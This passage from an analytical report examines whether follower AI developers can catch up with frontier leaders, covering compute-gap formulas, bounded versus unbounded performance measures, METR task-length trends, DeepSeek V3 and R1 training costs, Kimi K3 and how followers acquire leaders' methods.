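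The formula gives a shorter lag with newer growth rates. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software progress adds Ho's tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and a company with a tenfold deficit would be about seven months behind. That matches the lag of six to eight months measured in early 2026, but the match only weakly supports the formula because nobody outside the companies knows how large the real deficit is.

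*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured more directly how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracked over time the smallest training run that had reached that score. The required compute fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold on a weighted average. At the 16-fold rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's starting level in about 10 months without adding compute.

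The yearly fall ranged from twofold at one score level to 30,000-fold at another, and one reader objected that this spread made the method unreliable. The reader also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had skewed the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Even 16-fold is much faster than the 2.8-fold in *Meek Models*, partly because later developers can learn from existing models.

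### Efficiency gains also help the leader

Pilz and colleagues start from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms but pay more attention to how leaders use them. They distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper over time, so more developers can afford it. Training an image-recognition program to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget, large or small, buys better performance over time.

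A large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual might all want a new capability that requires a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it first, then the company and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two can't afford. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore keep appearing first among the biggest spenders, even as older ones spread.

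The scaling law shows both effects. Suppose the leader has 10^26 FLOP, the follower has 10^25, and a new algorithm makes everyone's compute ten times as effective. The follower's loss falls from 1.843 to 1.800, where the leader was, which is the access effect. The leader's loss falls from 1.800 to 1.770, a level nobody had reached, which is the performance effect. The gap narrows from 0.043 to 0.030, but the leader is still ahead.

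So *Meek Models* and Pilz et al. can both be right. Pilz et al. accept that the performance effect weakens when returns diminish or when a task has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has mattered little. But Pilz et al. expected rising investment to extend the leaders' advantage for at least the near future. They also note that in zero-sum competition, such as algorithmic trading, a very small lead can earn most of the reward.

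The two effects also appear in data on real models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to scale. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. That score was only 15 percent after a correction for guessing, so the compute needed for higher scores may have fallen less. They also estimate that shared algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year, which is close to the figure in *Meek Models*.

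The assumption that better algorithms help everyone equally is the one most likely to make the follower's position look better than it is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, largely the same MIT group tested this assumption by training transformers, the design behind modern language models, and the older networks they replaced. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Earlier research had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, the source of the 2.8-fold annual figure. At small scales, the group could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

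A hundredfold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. If that is the follower's rate and the leader's is 2.8-fold, the loss gap peaks after 4.3 years instead of 3.3, and the peak is about 80 percent higher.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence by treating the bias toward large scales as conclusively shown. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the group extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raised the same possibility but had too few frontier models of different sizes to test it. If the bias is real, it should matter most for universities and individuals, because a company that trains only one step below the frontier can already use most of the algorithms that need scale.

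Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap in loss still closes eventually, because an algorithm that favours large budgets has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. Secrecy could slow the follower further, but the gap would still close as long as some progress is shared. But they warn that the leaders may pull further ahead first, and that convergence may take a long time.

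## Does the gap close on the measures that matter?

On some measures the gap closes even when the leader's budget grows much faster than everyone else's, while on others the leader stays ahead permanently. The gap in loss eventually closes, but customers buy a model to answer a question, finish a project or beat a competitor's model. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson and colleagues work out which kinds of measure lead to convergence.

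### Meek and mighty measures

The paper compares two developers who start with the same effective compute, C0. Each year the leader's compute grows by a factor of b and the follower's by a smaller factor a. The follower's factor is still above 1, because better hardware and algorithms help everyone. P(C) is the performance that a developer gets from effective compute C, and it must change smoothly and never fall as compute rises. A measure is "meek" if, for every such pair of growth rates and every starting point:

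P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t → ∞

Any other measure is "mighty". On a mighty measure the follower never fully catches up, although the gap may stay constant instead of growing.

The first theorem is that every bounded measure is meek. As both developers' compute grows without limit, their scores approach the same best value, so the gap between them shrinks to zero. This applies to loss, which can't fall below L0, and to every benchmark scored out of 100 percent.

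The second theorem covers measures with no ceiling, which are meek only if they grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The theorem assumes that the measure's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.) The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t·log b + log C0 and t·log a + log C0. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C approaches a constant above zero. With the growth rates from *Meek Models*, 14-fold and 3.92-fold a year, that constant is about 0.66.

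Very few measures in use grow as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute grows a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP. A score that rises in line with log C, as Epoch AI's capabilities index roughly does, is already mighty. So in practice, the gap closes on measures that have a ceiling and persists on the rest.

The definition assumes that the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's indefinitely, but the follower may be able to grow its compute at the same rate. If the follower always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, the gap stays constant on a measure that rises with the logarithm of effective compute. On a measure that rises as a power of effective compute, the gap widens in absolute terms, but the leader's score remains the same multiple of the follower's.

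### One capability, two measures

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same coding model. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The other accepts a certain rate of failure and wants to hand over longer and longer tasks. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so cheap models eventually serve the first engineer nearly as well as expensive ones, but the length of the tasks the second engineer might hand over has no obvious limit.

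The two measures are closely related. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. Setting that equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

At a success rate of 50 percent, n is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can do. Here is what happens when both developers cut their errors to a tenth:

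| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error per step at first | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Task length at first | 69 steps | 34 steps | 35 steps |
| Error per step later | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| Task length later | 693 steps | 346 steps | 347 steps |

The gap in errors has shrunk tenfold and the gap in task length has grown tenfold, for the same two models.

If error rates fall with compute the way loss does, the length of the tasks a model can complete grows as a power of compute. With the Chinchilla exponent, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, and ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks that are 43 percent longer. On these assumptions, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lasting but not enormous lead.

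In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula and tested how many steps models could complete accurately. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then asked it to look up one word after another and keep a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. In a separate test of reasoning models, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and DeepSeek's R1 more than 100. By the formula, all three make errors on fewer than 1 percent of steps, so a test of single steps would show little difference between them.

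The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant through a task. Sinha and colleagues found that this assumption fails for models without reasoning training. When they planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier turns, the model made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models were not affected.

The other assumption, that models never correct their mistakes, matters more for catch-up. A model that reliably notices and repairs its errors might have no limit on task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, expect artificial general intelligence to have an "infinite" task length for this reason, though they note that it still wouldn't be able to do everything. Once a follower's model could also correct its errors this reliably, task length would no longer separate it from the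 leader's. The leader would also lose its lasting advantage if some errors remained however much compute a developer used, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous. Task length would then have a limit, and the gap would close.

Evidence that task length rises as a power of compute is limited. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that one exponent fitted the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. But the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they had to infer the Qwen models' task lengths from benchmark scores. They don't consider the result decisive.

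### The gap in METR's task lengths

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that each model would complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months for the best models.

Fogelson and colleagues use that trend to show how the gap changes with the measure. In their scenario, leader and follower are level in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The leader then follows METR's trend. The follower, whose budget is fixed, moves along the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Their formulas give these results:

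| Measure | Leader, December 2026 | Follower, December 2026 | Leader, January 2031 | Follower, January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 4-minute tasks | 98% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 86% | 52% | 100% | 92% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 65% | 25% | 99% | 77% |
| Task length at 50% success | 8 hours | 1.1 hours | about 1,000 hours | 16 hours |

The gap peaks at 10 points in early 2025 on 4-minute tasks, at 34 points in late 2026 on 1-hour tasks, and at 47 points in early 2028 on 4-hour tasks. A customer who keeps moving to longer tasks would therefore always find the leader well ahead, while one who stays with 1-hour tasks would see the gap almost disappear. Fogelson and colleagues describe the curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

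Few real followers have been measured on this scale. A reader commenting on *how far behind are open models* notes that METR put Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, at 58 minutes, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from that February. GPT-5, released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. The test is also becoming less useful for the best models, because METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

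The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

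In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any scale can show how much better one model is than another. Lewis argues that if task length were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. That is a good reason not to read the 1,000 hours in the table as a sixtyfold advantage in ability. The objection matters less to an engineer who wants to hand over long tasks, because that engineer cares about task length itself.

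### When any lead counts

A chess program's win rate against human champions can't exceed 100 percent, and a program running on a cheap smartphone can now beat any champion. Expensive computing power therefore no longer matters for beating humans.

Playing strength has no such obvious limit. The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, gives each player a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). Studies of several board games have found that strength rises as a power of compute. A program whose compute grows faster than its rival's should therefore beat that rival more and more often, even when both always beat humans. But draws can impose a ceiling even on contests between machines. Lewis notes that the best chess programs would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions to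 find out which is better.

In a winner-takes-all contest, the reward depends only on rank. If a government awards a contract to the highest-scoring model, the leader wins it whether it is ahead by 0.1 points or by 20. Performance can then converge while the biggest spender still gets all the reward. The two theorems don't apply here, because the reward depends on several developers' performance at once and can jump when one overtakes another.

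When luck affects the result of a two-way contest, it helps the follower, whose chance of winning approaches 50% as the gap closes. A small lead is therefore worth much more in a contest that the better model nearly always wins than in a sales pitch where the buyer might choose either product.

### How long is the long run?

The theorems don't predict when convergence will happen. As with loss, the gap between developers who start at the same level widens before it closes, so a widening gap is consistent with eventual convergence. Open-weight models have fallen further behind on 17 benchmarks since early 2025, but this doesn't refute the theorems, nor would a shrinking lag confirm them.

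Spending may also grow more slowly than the paper assumes. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures are meek if both developers' compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence takes longer. If revenue stops justifying larger training runs, the difference in compute may shrink, and followers could narrow the gap even on measures without a ceiling.

The assumption of shared progress looks weaker than it did when the paper came out in July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as concluding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and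 October 2025, probably mostly because AI is now doing AI research. If leaders keep such gains to themselves, convergence could come too late to matter for plans made today.

### Which uses of AI have a ceiling?

Once a model can transcribe recordings, copy figures from invoices or answer routine customer questions correctly nearly every time, a better one adds little. The same is true of some dangerous uses, where most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a certain threshold.

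However many short, separate jobs a company has, it needs only a model that can do one of them well. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or models could divide them up.

Work that nobody can divide this way has no clear ceiling. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Long research projects are similar. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond programming to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting points.

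Software engineering is harder to classify, because it depends on how closely people supervise the model. If a person has to understand and approve the code every few hours, a model's ability to work alone for a month adds little. Another reader of *how far behind are open models* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses Qwen3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model, because having to supervise it closely keeps the reader familiar with the code. A company that stops reading its code, however, has a strong reason to pay for the model that can work longest without help.

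Even supervised engineers may notice the difference between models for years. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's scale with data from inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the estimated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also cautions that its tasks are tidier than real jobs. If ordinary work is this much harder, even the best models are well short of the point where users would stop noticing improvements.

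Researchers also disagree about whether the gap closes on reliability. An autopilot that is right 99 percent of the time is useless, and Lewis suggests that for such uses nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent. Fogelson and colleagues show that if customers value each tenfold cut in errors equally, reliability measured this way has no ceiling and the leader's advantage lasts. But for most customers, the remaining errors would eventually cost less than a better model, and a cheaper model would then be good enough.

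## Did DeepSeek catch up because returns flattened or because a new method was cheap?

In the winter of 2024–25, DeepSeek released two models that came close to the best American ones. V3, released in December, was a pretrained model that was built efficiently. R1, released on January 20, added reasoning training to V3 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1. If DeepSeek got this close because more pretraining had stopped improving the leaders' models much, other followers could expect to get close too, and to stay there cheaply. If it did so because reasoning training was new and still cheap, the opportunity to catch up should have closed as the leaders spent more on that training.

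### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with many small networks, called experts, of which it uses only a few for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it is much cheaper to train than its size suggests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

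DeepSeek said in the same report that this figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. Bank of America called the training figure "misleading" because of what it omits, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

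Estimates for two other Chinese developers give a rough idea of the missing research costs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs made up 23 percent of MiniMax's research computing and 12 percent of Z.ai's. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research computing behind V3 would have cost $25 million to $45 million.

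The training figure itself is credible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek's chips could have done this in the reported time at only 23 percent of their peak speed, which is, if anything, slow. A separate formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

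### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe. They took the pretrained version of V3 and gave it no human-written examples of reasoning. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with the correct final result. Each answer's reward r_i then became a score relative to the rest of its group:

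A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training made the model more likely to produce answers with positive scores. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer because it checked its work and tried other approaches more often.

The formula helps explain why reasoning training needs a strong pretrained model. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Suppose the model writes a group of 16 answers to each question. If each answer has a 15.6 percent chance of being correct, 93 percent of groups will contain at least one correct answer, compared with only 15 percent of groups if the chance is 1 percent. Epoch AI concluded that most of the difficulty in making R1 had been in building V3.

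R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3 with a few thousand readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned V3 on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning answers that had passed a check. A last round of reinforcement learning improved general helpfulness as well as reasoning. DeepSeek published the costs later, in an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

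| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Going from V3 to R1 cost $294,000, about 5 percent of V3's training cost. This figure again leaves out preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

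R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, a mathematics exam, and o1 scored 79.2 percent. The two also performed about equally well in programming contests. But R1 correctly answered only 30 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 47 percent for o1. Reasoning training had closed the gap in mathematics without giving R1 as much factual knowledge as o1.

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent after R1's release. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) links the wider fall in technology shares to V3's apparent cheapness and R1's low price. Amodei found the reaction "baffling" because he expected companies to put any savings into training better models.

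### What each explanation implies

The case for flattening rests partly on events before R1. Most leading models since GPT-4 had used only modestly more training compute, so the frontier that followers were trying to reach advanced slowly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B temporarily caught up in mid-2024, before OpenAI released a reasoning model.

If more pretraining had stopped improving models and the leaders had nothing to replace it with, a follower with a fixed budget and a tenth of their effective compute would still have caught up. Better hardware and algorithms would have increased its effective compute about fourfold a year, closing the gap in about 20 months from January 2025, around September 2026. Keeping up would then have become cheaper every year, and only a new method could have put the leaders ahead again.

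Amodei offered a different explanation nine days after R1's release. He argued that reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could afford that, though they also needed a strong pretrained model to start from. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending on reasoning training to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

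The period when followers could afford to match leaders' spending on reasoning training might have been short. Suppose leaders start by spending $1 million and increase that tenfold every four months. A follower that can afford $10 million keeps up for four months, and one that can afford $100 million keeps up for eight, so a budget ten times larger adds only four months.

As growth in spending slows, the lag should lengthen even for a follower that always spends a tenth as much as the leaders. While spending grows tenfold every four months, the follower is four months behind. Once growth slows to fourfold a year, it is 20 months behind, or less if better algorithms also help it. When another new method appears, followers should be able to get close again while that method is still cheap.

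A third possibility is that DeepSeek benefited from the usual fall in training costs. In that case followers' lag behind the leaders should stay roughly constant, because leaders get the same savings and a new method would give followers no special opportunity. Matching an existing model would get cheaper every year, but keeping up with the newest models would cost more whenever leaders raised their budgets.

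### The lag after R1

Followers had not caught up with the leaders by September 2026 or by December. So the leaders cannot have run out of ways to improve, although returns to pretraining may still have diminished. DeepSeek also acted as though it had a use for more compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

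The growth of the lag since R1 on 17 benchmarks fits Amodei's argument better, but Raschka's launch-day figures show no such turning point.

Any widening was also much smaller than Amodei's argument suggested. The best estimate of the lag in early 2026 is six to eight months, not 20. He wrote that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would "rapidly cease", but more companies began making them. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba were all releasing strong reasoning models in 2026, so either keeping up cost less than he expected or followers found more money than he expected.

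### How long did reasoning training stay cheap?

Amodei was right that the method started out cheap. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives two American examples from 2025. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1, used less than 1 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01 percent as much.

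Some of this low cost came from copying, because Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on reasoning written by existing models. R1 probably didn't depend on such copying. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher said that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest its method works without OpenAI's outputs.

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected reasoning compute to keep growing rapidly for only about a year, then slow to the overall growth rate of training compute, about fourfold a year. It based this on o3, which OpenAI had trained with ten times the reasoning compute of o1 and released four months after o1.

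Epoch started from an estimate that R1's reasoning training had cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported. The error barely affects the forecast, because tenfold growth every four months makes up the difference in about two months.

Leaders don't publish what they spend on reasoning training, so outsiders can't check whether spending followed this path. OpenAI returned to pretraining with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, around the time Epoch's forecast implied that extra reasoning training would no longer bring large gains at low cost. Epoch also thought that progress might slow once growth in reasoning compute did. Progress had not slowed by late 2026, either because reasoning compute was still growing as fast or because leaders had found other ways to improve their models.

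### Kimi K3 and the return to larger models

Followers' own models are better evidence of what it takes to keep up. Moonshot released K2 seven months after V3. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3×10^24 FLOP, the same as V3.

A year later, Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3, which it released on July 16, 2026, publishing the weights later that month. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model yet, and used 104 billion per token, more than three times as many as K2. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as K2, pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2. Together, the extra compute and the efficiency gain would make K3's effective pretraining compute about eight times K2's.

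*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, summarises the reasons Moonshot gave in K3's technical report. Open-weight developers had spent two years improving post-training while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that if they kept applying better post-training to pretrained models of the same size, they would end up level with one another and further behind the best closed models. This is close to what Amodei had predicted, except that Moonshot was a follower and had found the money to respond.

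K3 came close to the frontier but did not reach it. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This index uses a different scale from Raschka's figures. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed both models overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use. K3 was weakest in difficult science. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 43.5 percent without tools, compared with 53.3 percent for Fable 5.

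K3 did beat both American models on some long programming tasks and in web research. One of those wins may overstate K3's advantage over Fable 5. Moonshot AI disclosed in the *Kimi K3* model card that Fable 5's safeguards had interfered in 35 percent of the tasks on one programming benchmark, and when that happens, a weaker Anthropic model takes over.

Moonshot's decision to build K3 is evidence against flat returns, because the company chose a much larger model even though it was short of computing power. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. But K3's results can't show how much the extra size helped, because Moonshot had also improved the model's design and expanded its post-training, creating 51.2 million isolated test environments for training and evaluation.

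Keeping up may also have stayed cheaper than Amodei expected. At V3's cost per operation, 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would cost about $16 million. That is a lower bound, since Moonshot may have trained on more text than it did for K2, and its spending on reasoning training is unknown.

### Was V3 just ordinary progress?

Cheap reasoning training explains R1 much better than it explains V3, which needed a strong pretraining run. Amodei considered V3 an expected result of falling costs. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He judged V3 worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o by the equivalent of a twofold difference in cost, so a model eight times cheaper than those two would fit the trend. Eight times V3's cost is $45 million, which is consistent with his statement that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions to train.

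The argument is reasonable, but Amodei chose every number in it, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. V3 looks more exceptional when compared with a model whose training compute is public. Josephson (2025) points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3. Llama came out only five months earlier, and if efficiency improves fourfold a year, five months of progress would explain less than a twofold saving.

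Much of that difference came from Llama's design, which used all 405 billion parameters for every token. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American companies. V3 was therefore far more efficient than Meta's best model but probably no more efficient than the closed leaders' models. The best explanation for it is thus ordinary progress by very good engineers.

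V3 also benefited a little from reasoning training, because DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on reasoning from an early model in the R1 series. Amodei nevertheless described it as a pure pretrained model. The finished V3 solved 39 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 16 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 16 percent for V3's pretrained version. Most of V3's advantage over Sonnet in mathematics therefore probably came from post-training.

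### Amodei's interest and his critics

Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and he argued in his essay for chip export controls that would hold DeepSeek back. A commenter on the AI critic Gary Marcus's blog quotes the charge that such controls "would help his company". genaiassembling writes in *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* that Amodei refused to recognise R1 as a breakthrough, and that many Chinese AI practitioners said they had lost respect for him.

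Amodei wrote that R1 essentially replicated o1 and was much less interesting than V3. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered far more important than R1. With R1-Zero, DeepSeek showed publicly that a model could learn to reason without human examples. OpenAI may already have known this but had not published the method. DeepSeek therefore deserves more credit than Amodei gave it, but the method's simplicity also supports his point that several companies could use it.

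Another critic, writing in *Anthropic CEO*, objected to Amodei's claim that V3 performed like American models seven to ten months older. The critic said the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was an updated version from October 2024, only two months before V3. If so, Amodei overstated V3's lag. The critic also thought Chinese models might soon take the lead, but almost two years later they had not.

These criticisms weaken Amodei's account of V3 more than his account of R1. DeepSeek's own figures show that reasoning training cost even less than outsiders had estimated, so the claim that it was cheap doesn't depend on Amodei's word.

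### The next new method

A cheap new method helps followers only if they can find out what it is. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic revealed much less about the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview, and followers took about seven months to reach roughly that level on Raschka's index. Secrecy may explain the longer delay, but Mythos may also have been more expensive to match.

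In 2024, OpenAI let customers see o1's answers but not the full reasoning that led to them. After studying R1, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI withheld it because fine-tuning on a limited amount of such reasoning is enough to turn a pretrained model into a competent reasoner.

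## How do followers obtain what leaders have learned?

Followers learn what leaders know by training on the answers of leaders' models, reading published research, hiring leaders' staff, working out secret methods for themselves and building on open-weight models. These approaches must save followers a lot of compute to help them catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The savings must also go mainly to followers, because a method that makes everyone equally efficient leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

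### Papers, staff and rediscovery

A published method saves followers the work of finding it, including the experiments that failed. DeepSeek's account of R1, for instance, gave other developers its reward formula and the order of its training stages, but they still had to make the method work with their own models and data. MiniMax and Z.ai use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, and Epoch AI takes this as a sign that borrowed ideas don't replace much testing. Even a follower that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

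Leaders read the same papers as followers and may well learn more from them, because DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their methods in detail while OpenAI and Anthropic now publish little about theirs.

Researchers who change employers can bring unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI. But leaders also hire from followers and universities, and they pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so hiring probably favours the leaders.

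Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information. DeepSeek's R1 is another example, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it took a tenth of o1's training compute. Rediscovery helps less when a leader's advance comes from many small improvements or from sheer compute, because there is no single idea to find.

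### Starting from someone else's model

An open-weight model gives a follower the result of pretraining as well as the recipe. A company that starts from V3's published weights, for example, avoids nearly all the cost of training a model like R1. aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, reports hearing that in much of Chinese AI, DeepSeek releases a model close to the frontier and others make up the rest through post-training.

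The borrowed model also limits how much followers can gain from post-training, the problem that led Moonshot to build the much larger K3. Developers could also stop releasing weights. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta seemed to be backing away from open ones.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In the original technique, from 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model don't normally see those probabilities, so a follower collects questions, saves the teacher's written answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest.

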